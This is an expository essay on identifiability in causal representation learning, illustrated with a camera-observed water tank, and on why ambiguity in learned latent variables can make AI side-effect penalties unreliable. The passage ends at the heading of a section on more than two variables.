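# Identifiability in causal representation learning and what it means for impact measures built on learned variables

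## Latent variables, interventions and measures of impact

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the causes in a scene, and the links between them, from raw recordings such as the pixels of an image. Classical causal inference starts with variables that are already defined. An economist who asks whether schooling raises wages already has a column of data for each. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) observed that most work on causality takes its variables as given, and they described the missing step as "the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations". These are latent variables, which nobody observes directly but which generate what an instrument records. Identifiability results establish when, and to what extent, the data determine the latent variables.

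Impact measures come from the AI safety literature. An impact measure is a score for how much an agent's action changes the world, and designers subtract it from the agent's reward to discourage side effects. Computing the score requires variables in which to measure the change. An agent that works from camera images may have to learn these variables, and if the learned variables are ambiguous, the score may be too.

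### A tank and a camera

Suppose a camera photographs a water tank with an inlet valve, and the photographs are the only data. Let V₁ be the opening of the valve and V₂ the water level, both measured as deviations from their usual values, so either can be negative. Opening the valve raises the level, but scooping water out does not move the valve. Researchers use toy examples of about this size. *CausalVAE* (2020) introduced a synthetic image collection called Flow, in which the size of a ball affects the height of the water, and the water and a hole in the container together determine the outflow. The collection has about 8,000 images of 96 × 96 pixels, according to *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2023).

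A structural causal model describes such a system with one equation per variable:

V_i := f_i(parents of V_i, U_i)

The parents of V_i are its direct causes. U_i is a random term for everything else that moves V_i, and the U terms are independent of one another. The sign := marks a direction: the right side determines the left, and one may not rearrange the equation as in algebra. For the tank, a simple choice is

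V₁ := U₁
V₂ := 2V₁ + U₂

where U₁ covers whoever turns the handle, U₂ covers things like the pressure in the supply pipe, and the 2 is arbitrary.

Drawing an arrow from every parent to its child gives the causal graph, here V₁ → V₂. The usual theory requires that the arrows never form a loop. The joint density of the variables then splits into one factor per variable:

p(v₁, …, v_n) = ∏ p_i(v_i | parents of v_i)

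which for the tank is p(v₁, v₂) = p₁(v₁) · p₂(v₂ | v₁). Each factor is a mechanism. The chain rule of probability would equally allow p(v₂) · p(v₁ | v₂), so the arrow must add something that the joint density lacks. It adds a claim about change: someone can replace p₁ and leave p₂ as it was. Put the valve on a new schedule, and the level still responds to the valve exactly as before. In the reversed product, the same new schedule would in general disturb both factors.

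The mixing function f represents the camera, which turns the state of the tank into an image, X = f(V). (This f is unrelated to the numbered f_i.) It maps n numbers to d numbers, where n is 2 and d may be a million. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) use the same two-variable set-up in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* and assume that f is smooth and one-to-one, with a smooth inverse, and that n is known. One-to-one means that two different states of the tank never produce the same image. This assumption fails if a wall hides the valve, because the image then shows only the level, which depends partly on U₂, and no method could recover the valve opening from it. Many models also add noise to the image, but Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) point out in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* that, for suitable noise with a fixed distribution,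 it is enough to analyse the noiseless case.

An encoder, or unmixing function, is a learned map h from an image X to n numbers, Z = h(X). If training found h = f⁻¹, then Z would equal V. In general, Z = h(f(V)), and the numbers come without labels such as "valve".

Pixels are a poor substitute for the variables an encoder learns. As Moran and Aragam (2026) write in their review *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, individual pixels carry no causal content, and intervening on one is generally meaningless. For example, turning a single pixel blue does not change the water in the scene.

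### Interventions and environments

An intervention replaces one of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. It is perfect (also called hard) if the new mechanism does not depend on the variable's parents, so a density p̃₂(v₂) replaces p₂(v₂ | v₁). For example, a technician disconnects the inlet pipe and uses a hose to fill the tank to a level drawn at random. The handle still turns, but it no longer affects the level. A soft (or imperfect) intervention changes the mechanism and may keep the dependence. For example, if limescale narrows the pipe, the equation becomes V₂ := V₁ + U₂, which halves the valve's effect on the level. The valve has no parents in this model, so any change to its mechanism counts as perfect.

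A perfect intervention does not have to hold a variable constant. Textbook interventions often do, but the main theorems of von Kügelgen and colleagues require densities that are positive everywhere, which rules out holding a level at exactly 30 centimetres. *Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) uses "soft" as an umbrella term for constants, deterministic functions of the parents, random draws and the null intervention, which changes nothing. The narrower contrast between perfect and soft interventions is more useful here, because identifiability depends on whether the intervention removes the variable's link to its parents.

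An environment is one dataset among several that share a mixing function but differ in some of the mechanisms. If I^e is the set of variables whose mechanisms differ in environment e, then

p^e(v) = ∏_{i in I^e} p_i^e(v_i | parents) · ∏_{j not in I^e} p_j(v_j | parents)

For the tank, the data could be three folders of photographs, one from ordinary operation, one from a month when the valve followed a different schedule, and one from the month of the hose. The learning algorithm has the folder names, but in the harder versions of the problem it has no record of which mechanism changed in which folder. The photographs are also unpaired, so no photograph in the second folder has a partner in the first that shows the same afternoon with only the valve set differently. The camera has to stay in the same place across all three folders, because moving it would change f.

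Biology supplies some of the most natural examples outside toy worlds. Moran and Aragam describe experiments in which CRISPR gene editing perturbs one gene at a time, and each perturbation yields its own dataset of gene expression across many cells. The latent variables would be biological processes. Assuming that each edit acts on just one of these processes is convenient, but it may not be true.

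### What it means for the data to fix the variables

A statistical model is a family of distributions p_θ, one for each setting θ of its parameters. The model is identifiable if the map from θ to p_θ is injective, that is, if different parameters always give different distributions. The normal model with mean μ and standard deviation σ > 0 is identifiable. If σ could also be negative, σ = 3 and σ = −3 would give the same distribution, and no amount of data could distinguish them, though data could still determine μ and the absolute value of σ.

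In causal representation learning, θ contains the mixing function, the causal graph and the mechanisms, and p_θ is the distribution of the images (one per environment, if there are several). Plain identifiability is usually impossible here, because of an ambiguity as harmless as the sign of σ. Suppose one model records the water level in centimetres and another in inches. The second model can convert back to centimetres inside its mixing function, so the two produce identical images. The same is true of any smooth, invertible transformation of the level, and of listing the level before the valve.

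The theory therefore uses a weaker notion of identifiability. Parameter settings that give the same distribution form an equivalence class. A model is identifiable up to some kind of transformation if any two members of a class differ only by a transformation of that kind. Von Kügelgen and colleagues aim for identifiability up to permutation and elementwise transformation. Another solution in the same class may then reorder the variables, relabelling the graph's arrows to match, and apply a separate invertible function to each variable, but it may not mix one variable, such as the valve, into another, such as the level.

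Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe the leftover freedom directly as a set of maps on the latent space. Let two models a and b produce the same distribution of images. Take a latent state z from model a, render it as an image with f_a, and decode that image with the inverse of f_b:

A(z) = f_b⁻¹(f_a(z))

This A is an indeterminacy transformation, which maps model a's latent code for each photograph to model b's. If the only such map is the identity, which leaves every point where it is, the model is strongly identifiable and each photograph has a single latent code. Otherwise, how far a user can trust the learned coordinates depends on the size and shape of the set of A's. A set that contains only changes of unit is fairly harmless for most purposes, but one that contains mixtures of valve and level is a more serious problem because a single learned coordinate may combine the two.

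The definition of identifiability compares distributions rather than samples, as if the algorithm knew the exact probability of every possible photograph in every folder. Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe identifiability as an asymptotic property that finite data never achieve. A negative result means that two models share a distribution, so no number of further photographs from the same environments will separate them. A positive result leaves open how many photographs a good estimate would take, and there is little theory on this question. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove finite-sample error bounds for the case where both the mixing and the causal model are linear, and they know of only one earlier paper with such bounds. They write that even for linear models, basic properties such as consistency (whether the estimate converges to the truth as data accumulate) remain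 poorly understood.

Bynum and colleagues respond to the same gap by changing the definition. They count a causal quantity as identifiable if, given a stated prior over causal models, some estimator within a stated class comes within ε of the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ. They then use a finite computer search to look for such an estimator. This answers practical questions about small samples, but the answer depends on the prior, the class and the search, so it can't replace the older notion when one wants to know what the data rule out in principle.

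Even when the data single out a good solution, the optimiser may stop at a poor one. Moran and Aragam describe the loss surfaces in this field as highly nonconvex, with many places to get stuck. It is harder to notice when training succeeds but the model learns the wrong variables. Good reconstructions are no evidence that the encoder has found the valve, because their quality depends only on p_θ and not on which θ produced that distribution. A generative model can therefore produce flawless pictures of the tank while its internal variables correspond to nothing in the tank.

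### Scoring an agent's impact

The standard illustration of a side effect is a robot that has to carry a box across a room. If its reward mentions only the box, it will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argued that designers cannot list every such vase in advance, and considered penalising "change to the environment" in general. Most proposals since then have the form

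total reward = task reward − λ · d(outcome, baseline)

The baseline is the state or course of events with which one compares the outcome. The deviation measure d measures the difference, and λ sets how much that difference counts against the task. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote an early version as U = u − μR, where the penalty R compares the world with one in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the choice of baseline from the choice of d. Their two examples show how large λ should be. The penalty should outweigh the few seconds saved by walking through a vase, but not the whole value of an omelette, which requires broken eggs. Judging by the summary in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the literature still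 uses this structure in late 2026.

Using the starting state as the baseline works badly wherever things change by themselves. An agent penalized for every departure from the starting state has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause, such as other people eating their lunch. Designers therefore usually compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But doing nothing is not always safe, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a highway.

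Suppose a robot opens the tank's inlet valve to water some plants. With the do-nothing baseline and plain distance in the water level, its penalty is λ·|v₂ − v₂′|, where v₂′ is the level the tank would have had if the robot had left the valve alone. The robot has only the camera, so it must compute the penalty from Z. The encoder turns the photograph of the outcome into numbers, but the learned mechanisms must be used to predict the baseline, because the robot cannot photograph what would have happened if it had done nothing.

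Measuring d in pixels would avoid the encoder, but turning a bright red handle slightly may change more of the image than adding several centimetres of clear water. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned that such penalties "may be very sensitive to the representation of the state". Its example was a spinning fan, which can count as a constant or a constantly changing environment, depending on the variables and the metric. Armstrong and Levinstein were less worried, because they wanted to describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and thought none needed a perfect definition. Even a badly defined variable, they argued, sorts possible worlds into cells, and one can compare the probabilities of those cells with and without the AI. Both positions could be right, for different choices of d, but both had in mind variables that people pick.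 Lindner and colleagues note that an advanced system might do better by changing its own features, and that designers would then lose control over how fine-grained those features are.

Suppose, then, that two encoders h_a and h_b each belong to a model that reproduces every folder of photographs exactly. The robot opens the valve; x is the resulting image and x′ is the image that the do-nothing baseline would have given. Will the two encoders give the action the same impact score? In symbols, with z = h_a(x) and z′ = h_a(x′), the question is whether

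d(A(z), A(z′)) = d(z, z′)

for every indeterminacy transformation A that the data leave open. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a computation identifiable when its output is the same for all models that fit the data equally well. Plain distance already fails when one encoder works in centimetres and the other in inches, and a designer could repair that by adjusting λ. If one encoder's second variable is the level and the other's is a blend of level and valve, a new λ will not in general help, and neither will more photographs of the same kind. The random seed of the training run could then decide whether the penalty stops the robot.

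## Why a single dataset leaves the latent variables undetermined

Suppose the robot's designers have only the first folder, the photographs from ordinary operation. How much they can learn about the tank from these photographs depends on what they assume about the camera and the latent variables. The remaining ambiguity is mild under strong assumptions but much worse for a realistic camera. Statisticians understood the cases with strong assumptions long before neural networks were trained on images.

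### Rotations in the linear Gaussian model

Factor analysis, a standard method in psychometrics, explains many measurements by a few latent factors. It assumes

X = BZ + noise

where the components of Z are independent standard normal variables and the matrix B takes the place of the camera. Let P be any rotation matrix and Pᵀ its transpose, which undoes the rotation. Then BZ = (BP)(PᵀZ), as Moran and Aragam write it out, so a second analyst can use BP as the mixing matrix and PᵀZ as the factors. The new factors are again independent standard normals. With two factors, the density is

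p(z) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance of z from the origin, and a rotation preserves that distance. The two analysts therefore assign the same probability to every possible dataset.

A rotation by 45 degrees sends (z₁, z₂) to (0.71z₁ − 0.71z₂, 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂). The state (1, 0), in which only the first factor differs from its average, becomes (0.71, 0.71), in which both differ equally. Any other angle would fit the data just as well. A penalty on the second factor alone would be 0 for an analyst using the original variables and 0.71 for one using the rotated variables.

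Counting unknowns also shows the problem, and Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) use it as an intuitive justification in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. Covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so two measurements provide only three numbers, two variances and one covariance. A 2 × 2 mixing matrix has four unknown entries even without noise, so one unknown, the angle of rotation, remains.

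Analysts can remove the rotation by convention, for example by requiring B to be triangular, so that the first measurement depends only on the first factor, the second only on the first two, and so on. This makes the answer unique, but Moran and Aragam point out that it also ties the first factor to whichever measurement comes first. The answer therefore depends partly on the order of the columns in the dataset.

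### Independent sources that are not Gaussian

Independent component analysis (ICA) removes the rotation by changing one assumption, requiring that the sources not be Gaussian. The model is X = AS, where A is an unknown square matrix and the sources S are independent. In the usual illustration, two people speak in a room and two microphones each record a weighted sum of their voices.

Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis*, use a picture to show why non-Gaussian sources help. They draw two sources from uniform distributions, so the points (s₁, s₂) fill a square. A mixing matrix A with columns (2, 2) and (3, 1) turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges run in those two directions. The columns of A can therefore be read from the edges in a plot of the recordings, up to their lengths. A standardised Gaussian cloud is round, so it has no edges that would reveal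 the columns.

The argument also works for distributions without edges. Standardise the data so that only a rotation remains unknown, and suppose that rotating the true sources by an angle φ gives a pair Y that is again independent. The log density of an independent pair is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so its mixed second derivative is zero. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log densities of the true sources, the chain rule turns this condition into

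sin φ · cos φ · [ℓ₁″(s₁) − ℓ₂″(s₂)] = 0 for all s₁ and s₂

If φ is a multiple of 90 degrees, the rotation only reorders the sources and flips signs. For any other angle, the bracket must be zero for every pair of values, so both second derivatives must equal the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so the source is Gaussian. Other angles are therefore possible only if both sources are Gaussian, and a single Gaussian source adds no ambiguity. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove this for any number of sources.

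A more general result, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, dates from the 1950s. Comon's *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (1994) applied it to the mixing problem and showed that the data determine A except for the order and scale of its columns. No method can do better in this model, because A can compensate for any change in the latent variables' units or order, just as the camera can for the tank's variables. Xi and Bloem-Reddy explain that factor analysis lacks this freedom of scale because it fixes the latent distribution in advance, whereas ICA learns it.

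A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than its parts, so in practice algorithms search for the least Gaussian combinations of the recordings. One measure of distance from a Gaussian is kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean zero and variance one is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform source, but only −0.6 for an equal mixture of two uniform sources. Turning the angle until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible recovers a source.

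### The Darmois construction

A camera maps the tank's state to an image nonlinearly. When the mixing can be nonlinear, the ambiguity in scale widens to any elementwise transformation, because functions of independent variables are also independent. More seriously, mixtures of the sources can now be independent too.

In 1952 the statistician Georges Darmois gave a method for constructing such blends. It needs as many observed numbers as latent variables, so we start with any encoder that reduces each photograph of the tank to two numbers, x₁ and x₂, without losing information. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, state the method as follows.

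1. Let y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), the share of photographs whose first number is at most x₁.
2. Among photographs with the same first number, let y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).
3. If there are more variables, continue in the same way and condition each one on all those before it.

The value y₁ is a rank expressed as a fraction. One tenth of the photographs have y₁ below 0.1, two tenths have y₁ below 0.2, and so on, so y₁ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the same reason, y₂ is uniform within each group of photographs that share a value of x₁. Because y₂ has the same distribution in every group, it is independent of y₁, whatever the original data looked like.

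The tank shows how little this independence means. Let U₁ and U₂ be standard normal, and suppose that the first encoder was perfect, so that the recipe starts from the valve opening V₁ and the water level V₂ = 2V₁ + U₂. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Taking the valve first gives

y₁ = Φ(v₁) = Φ(u₁)
y₂ = Φ(v₂ − 2v₁) = Φ(u₂)

and taking the level first gives

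y₁ = Φ(v₂/√5) = Φ(0.89u₁ + 0.45u₂)
y₂ = Φ(√5 · (v₁ − 0.4v₂)) = Φ(0.45u₁ − 0.89u₂)

Both pairs are independent, and a suitable decoder can reproduce every photograph from either. Only the first pair contains the valve, and only the second contains the level. Inside Φ, the second pair is the first rotated and reflected, which is the same ambiguity that arose with Gaussian variables. Worse starting variables would have made no difference, because the recipe works with any variable in first place. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the result as absurd, since on independence alone any observed variable could count as one of the components.

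In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998; journal version 1999) concluded that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted. Unlike in the linear case, the differences between these solutions are not trivial.

Even the exact distribution of the sources does not determine them. Suppose two independent sources are uniform between 0 and 1. We can convert each to a standard normal with the inverse of Φ, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back with Φ. The point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71), and finally (0.76, 0.76). The output is again uniform on the square, although each new coordinate depends on both old ones. In the linear case the edges of the square revealed the mixing, but this map moves points within the square without changing its outline. Gresele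 and colleagues describe the same construction for any smooth independent sources.

### Twelve thousand trained models

In the 2010s, many researchers hoped that neural networks could separate the factors behind images without labels, a goal they called disentanglement. Most used variational autoencoders, which train an encoder and a decoder together and push the encoder's output towards a simple distribution. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) challenged this work with a theorem and a large experiment in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

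The theorem shows that, for any two or more independent latent variables with a density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every input. The 45-degree map on the square is an example. A method that receives only images cannot distinguish the original latent variables from the transformed ones, so if its output matches one set, it is entangled with the other.

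They trained 12,600 models, covering every combination of six methods, six regularisation strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image collections. All used the same network architecture. The collections came with the true factors, so the team could score how well each model had separated them. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the random seed.

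They also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error, for instance, was little use. In another test, they chose settings that had scored well before and compared the resulting model with one picked at random. With the same data and score but a new seed, the chosen settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. When both the data and the score changed, the figure fell to 54.9%, little better than chance.

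Many equally good solutions would produce a spread across seeds, but so would an optimiser that sometimes stops early at a poor solution. The spread therefore isn't a clean test of the theorem. Locatello and colleagues also acknowledged that the theorem concerns arbitrary generative models, and that real images may have structure a method can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally settle on the disentangled solution. Disentanglement is possible, but it requires some assumption beyond independence, and a user who can't name that assumption has little reason to rely on it.

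Later work mostly tried to supply the missing assumption. One line of research adds side information such as time stamps or class labels, though its first results for nonlinear mixing predate the experiment. Another restricts the mixing function. Gresele and colleagues proposed that each source should influence the observations in its own direction, so that the columns of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of the mixing function) are orthogonal. The tank's camera would meet this condition if the handle and the water never affected the same pixel, though a shadow of the handle on the water could break it. Gresele and colleagues showed that the condition excludes a large class of the known counterexamples, but not that only the true sources remain. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) examined which classes of mixing functions are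 narrow enough to identify the sources.

### Noises in place of causes

ICA looks for independent variables, but causal variables such as the valve and the level are usually dependent. This dependence would remain a problem even if someone solved nonlinear ICA.

The structural equations compute V from the noise terms. For the tank, V = r(U) with r(u₁, u₂) = (u₁, 2u₁ + u₂), so

X = f(V) = f(r(U))

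If we treat the composition of f and r as the camera and U as the latent variables, the new model produces exactly the same photographs, but its latent variables are independent and its causal graph has no arrows. von Kügelgen and colleagues call this model the "spurious ICA solution". Applying the Darmois recipe to the valve first gave the same solution, up to elementwise functions. Gresele and colleagues note that the recipe returns independent components even when the true sources are dependent, so finding independent components is not evidence that the true causes are independent.

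The choice between U and V matters a great deal for an impact measure. Suppose the robot opens the valve one unit further than in the do-nothing baseline, and everything else stays the same. The water level V₂ rises by 2, while the noise U₂ does not change. A penalty on the second latent variable is therefore 2λ in the model that uses V and zero in the model that uses U, so under the U model the robot could flood the room without incurring a penalty on that variable.

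The problem would be more limited if the mixing were linear and the noise non-Gaussian. If the camera were a matrix F and r a matrix R, ICA would recover the product FR up to order and scale, but not F and R separately. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that with nonlinear mixing, the data do not determine even the composition of f and r.

Even if the true V were known, a single dataset would in general determine the graph only up to Markov equivalence, which groups together all graphs that imply the same conditional independences. For two dependent variables, the graphs valve → level and level → valve are equivalent. Stronger assumptions can settle the direction. Hyvärinen and colleagues review the case of linear equations with non-Gaussian noise and no loops, where the data do determine the arrows, but the variables in that case are observed. Moran and Aragam accordingly distinguish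 statistical identifiability, which concerns the latent variables and the mixing, from causal identifiability, which concerns the graph, and neither implies the other.

### Which ambiguities remain

Xi and Bloem-Reddy give a single rule that covers all these cases. A modeller chooses a class F of possible mixing functions and a class P of possible latent distributions. Each class allows certain maps of the latent space:

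A(F) = all maps f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a, with f_a and f_b in F
A(P) = all invertible maps that carry some distribution in P to a distribution in P

Their theorem is that the indeterminacy transformations of the model are exactly the maps in both sets, A(F) ∩ A(P).

If two models produce the same distribution of images, then f_a(Z_a) and f_b(Z_b) have the same distribution. Applying f_b⁻¹ to both shows that A(Z_a), where A = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a, has the same distribution as Z_b, so A is in both sets. Reversing these steps proves the converse. The argument requires all mixing functions in the class to be one-to-one and to have the same set of possible images.

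| Model | Maps the mixing class allows | Maps the latent class allows | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Invertible linear maps | Maps that preserve the standard normal | Rotations and reflections |
| Linear ICA | Invertible linear maps | Maps between independent, non-Gaussian distributions | Reordering and rescaling |
| Nonlinear ICA | Smooth invertible maps | Maps between independent distributions | Reordering, elementwise functions and many blends |
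| Nonlinear mixing, any causal graph | Smooth invertible maps | Maps between any distributions | Every smooth invertible map |

The last row follows from the chain rule of probability, which factorises any joint density along some graph. If the modeller allows every graph, the class of latent distributions excludes none. Allowing causes to depend on one another therefore leaves more ambiguity than in ICA, where independence rules out some maps.

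A modeller can shrink either class, even until their intersection contains only the identity. Xi and Bloem-Reddy do this by fixing the latent distribution and allowing only increasing triangular mixing functions, in which the first output depends on the first latent variable, the second on the first two, and so on. Every observation then has a single latent code. But the inverse of the Darmois construction is also triangular, and Gresele and colleagues point out that ordering the observed variables differently gives a different solution. Two laboratories that agree on an order will agree on the code, but that code need not contain the water level.

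The other way to shrink the set is to collect more environments. Because they share a mixing function, the same map has to work in every one of them, provided the modeller knows which data came from which. For environments 1, 2 and so on, the remaining ambiguity is

A(F) ∩ A(P¹) ∩ A(P²) ∩ …

so another environment can remove maps but never add any. Consider a linear camera and two independent Gaussian sources, the case in which one dataset leaves every rotation open. In the first folder both sources have standard deviation 1. In the second they are still independent, but one has standard deviation 1 and the other 2. A rotation by 45 degrees would give the second folder's latent variables a covariance of −1.5, so they would no longer be independent, and the model rules that rotation out. Only reorderings and sign changes survive. If both standard deviations had doubled instead, the second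 cloud would be as round as the first, and the extra folder would have removed nothing.

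## How perfect interventions recover the variables up to order and scale

With a linear camera and independent Gaussian sources, one extra folder was enough to rule out a 45-degree rotation. The tank's camera is nonlinear and its two variables depend on each other, so the folders have to rule out every smooth blend of valve and level. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that the three folders (ordinary operation, the new valve schedule and the hose) can be enough to do this, even if nobody knows the form of the camera or the mechanisms.

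As an example, let U₁ and U₂ again be standard normal. In the valve folder, the average opening is 1 instead of 0, with the same spread. In the hose folder, the technician draws the level from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, regardless of the valve opening.

### The smallest ambiguity that interventions can leave

Suppose models a and b both fit the data, with encoders h_a and h_b and graphs G_a and G_b. Von Kügelgen and colleagues count them as equivalent if

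h_b(x) = P(φ(h_a(x))) and G_b = π(G_a)

Here φ is the elementwise transformation, smooth with a smooth inverse, and P reorders the coordinates according to a permutation π. The same π must map model a's graph onto model b's, so model b has an arrow from π(i) to π(j) exactly when model a has one from i to j. For example, the level may become the first coordinate, but then the arrow must run from the second coordinate to the first. If causes must be listed before effects, the tank's variables cannot be reordered. In a tank with two inlet valves, the valves could be swapped, because nothing in the graph distinguishes them. For a graph without arrows, any order is allowed, and the definition matches the usual one in nonlinear ICA.

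Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, still give recovery up to order and scale as a common definition of success. They say a weaker version is often more realistic, where groups of variables are recovered but the variables within a group may remain mixed with one another.

No further interventions can shrink the class. Take the models in centimetres and inches again, and suppose the technician uses the hose in a new way, with density p̃₂ for the level in centimetres. The model in inches can reproduce the new folder by using

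q̃₂(z₂) = 2.54 · p̃₂(2.54 · z₂)

for its own second variable and leaving its other mechanism alone. The same substitution works for any elementwise function, with its derivative in place of the factor 2.54. It also works for soft interventions and for interventions on several variables at once. Von Kügelgen and colleagues state this as a proposition: for every intervention on the variables of one model, an equivalent model has an intervention on equally many variables that produces the same images. Another month of experiments will therefore never reveal the unit of the level, or even whether the learned scale is evenly spaced. That takes other information, such as a ruler in the picture.

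### How three folders separate the valve from the level

Let h be the encoder of any candidate model that fits all three folders, and let ψ = f⁻¹ ∘ h⁻¹ be the map from its code z to the true state v. This ψ is an indeterminacy transformation, and the aim is to show that it mixes nothing. Write p for the true densities and q for the candidate's, with a tilde for a mechanism after an intervention. Changing variables from v to z multiplies a density by |det J|, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of ψ. The three folders then give three equations:

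ordinary: q₁(z₁) · q₂(z₂ | z₁) = p₁(ψ₁) · p₂(ψ₂ | ψ₁) · |det J|
valve: q̃₁(z₁) · q₂(z₂ | z₁) = p̃₁(ψ₁) · p₂(ψ₂ | ψ₁) · |det J|
hose: q₁(z₁) · q̃₂(z₂) = p₁(ψ₁) · p̃₂(ψ₂) · |det J|

where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are functions of both z₁ and z₂. These equations assume that the candidate attributes each folder to the right variable. The opposite case needs a separate argument, which comes later.

Dividing the valve equation by the ordinary one removes everything the two folders share:

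q̃₁(z₁) / q₁(z₁) = p̃₁(ψ₁(z)) / p₁(ψ₁(z))

The left side does not depend on z₂, so the derivative of the right side with respect to z₂ must be zero:

0 = (p̃₁/p₁)′(ψ₁(z)) · ∂ψ₁/∂z₂

If the ratio p̃₁/p₁ is never flat, the first factor is never zero, so the second must always be zero. The true valve opening is then a function of z₁ alone.

This ratio measures how much more common a photograph is in the valve folder than in the ordinary one, and one can estimate it without knowing anything about valves. In the example it equals exp(v₁ − ½), so its logarithm is the valve opening minus a constant. The ratio does not depend on the level because the level responds to the valve in the same way in both folders.

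The level is harder, because its ordinary mechanism involves the valve. Since ψ₁ depends only on z₁, the determinant in the hose equation splits into two factors, and the factor for the valve cancels against q₁ and p₁. What remains is

q̃₂(z₂) = p̃₂(ψ₂(z₁, z₂)) · |∂ψ₂/∂z₂|

For each fixed z₁, the function z₂ ↦ ψ₂(z₁, z₂) therefore carries the density q̃₂ to the density p̃₂. On a line, only two smooth invertible functions can do this, one increasing and one decreasing. ψ₂ cannot switch between them as z₁ varies, so it must be the same function of z₂ for every z₁. The true level then depends only on z₂, and ψ does not mix the variables.

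This last step needs a perfect intervention. If the hose had left the level partly dependent on the valve, the equation would contain q̃₂(z₂ | z₁) and p̃₂(ψ₂ | ψ₁), and a different function could satisfy it for each valve opening. An extreme case is a month in which only the supply pressure U₂ becomes more variable. The model that uses U₂ in place of the level fits the data in that folder as well as the true model does.

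### What the two-variable theorem assumes

The designers need to know which folder shows ordinary operation, but they don't need to know which of the other two belongs to the valve. If they observed the valve and the level directly, one intervention would be enough to determine the direction of the arrow between them. They need a second because they see both only through a camera whose workings they don't know.

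The densities must be smooth and positive everywhere, or at least on a rectangle of possible states, so that the ratios exist. The ratio of the new mechanism's density to the old one's must also change with the variable everywhere. If the new valve schedule matched the old one for all openings below the usual value, the ratio would be constant for those photographs and would carry no information about the valve. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that if two or more variables have such a region, a model can mix them nonlinearly inside it without changing any folder.

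Even the linear tank violates the strict form of this condition. For the hose folder, the logarithm of the ratio changes with the level at the rate 0.75v₂ − 2v₁, which is zero on a line of states. The argument still holds here because the steps above use the condition only for the valve. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) uses a weaker version in its theorems that allows exceptions on a set of measure zero.

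Faithfulness, a standard assumption in causal discovery, rules out coincidental independence. If opening the valve also opened a drain that removed exactly as much water as the valve let in, the valve and the water level would be independent despite the arrows between them. Without such cancellations, if V₁ and V₂ are dependent, the candidate must also have an arrow, because separate functions of two dependent variables are also dependent.

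### When the model attributes the folders to the wrong variables

A candidate might explain the hose folder by a change to its first variable and the valve folder by a change to its second. If the true and candidate graphs disagree about whether there is an arrow, much the same calculation as before contradicts faithfulness. If both have one, dividing the hose equation by the ordinary one gives

q̃₁(z₁) / q₁(z₁) = p̃₂(ψ₂) / p₂(ψ₂ | ψ₁)

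The right side now involves both true variables, so taking derivatives no longer forces any part of J to be zero. This equation alone would allow each learned variable to be any blend of the two.

A different argument excludes most such candidates. Call the right side W. It is a property of the photograph, and according to the candidate it depends only on z₁. The candidate also explains the valve folder by a change to its second variable alone, so z₁, and with it W, must have the same distribution in the ordinary and valve folders. In the example,

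ln W = ½U₂² − ⅛V₂² − ln 2

Its average is −0.82 in the ordinary folder and −1.32 in the valve folder, where the water is usually higher, so the wrong attribution cannot fit the data.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues require W to have different distributions in these two folders, which they call a genericity condition. Formally, there must be a continuous function φ for which the average of φ(W) differs between the folders. The average of W itself is 1 in both, but the average of its logarithm differs. They argue that mechanisms chosen without regard to one another should satisfy the condition, which seems reasonable for the valve and the hose. However, the condition can fail when there is symmetry. If valve openings were skewed in ordinary operation and the new schedule were their exact mirror image around zero, W would have the same distribution in both folders. The theorem would then give no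 guarantee, although a false solution need not exist.

### More than two variables

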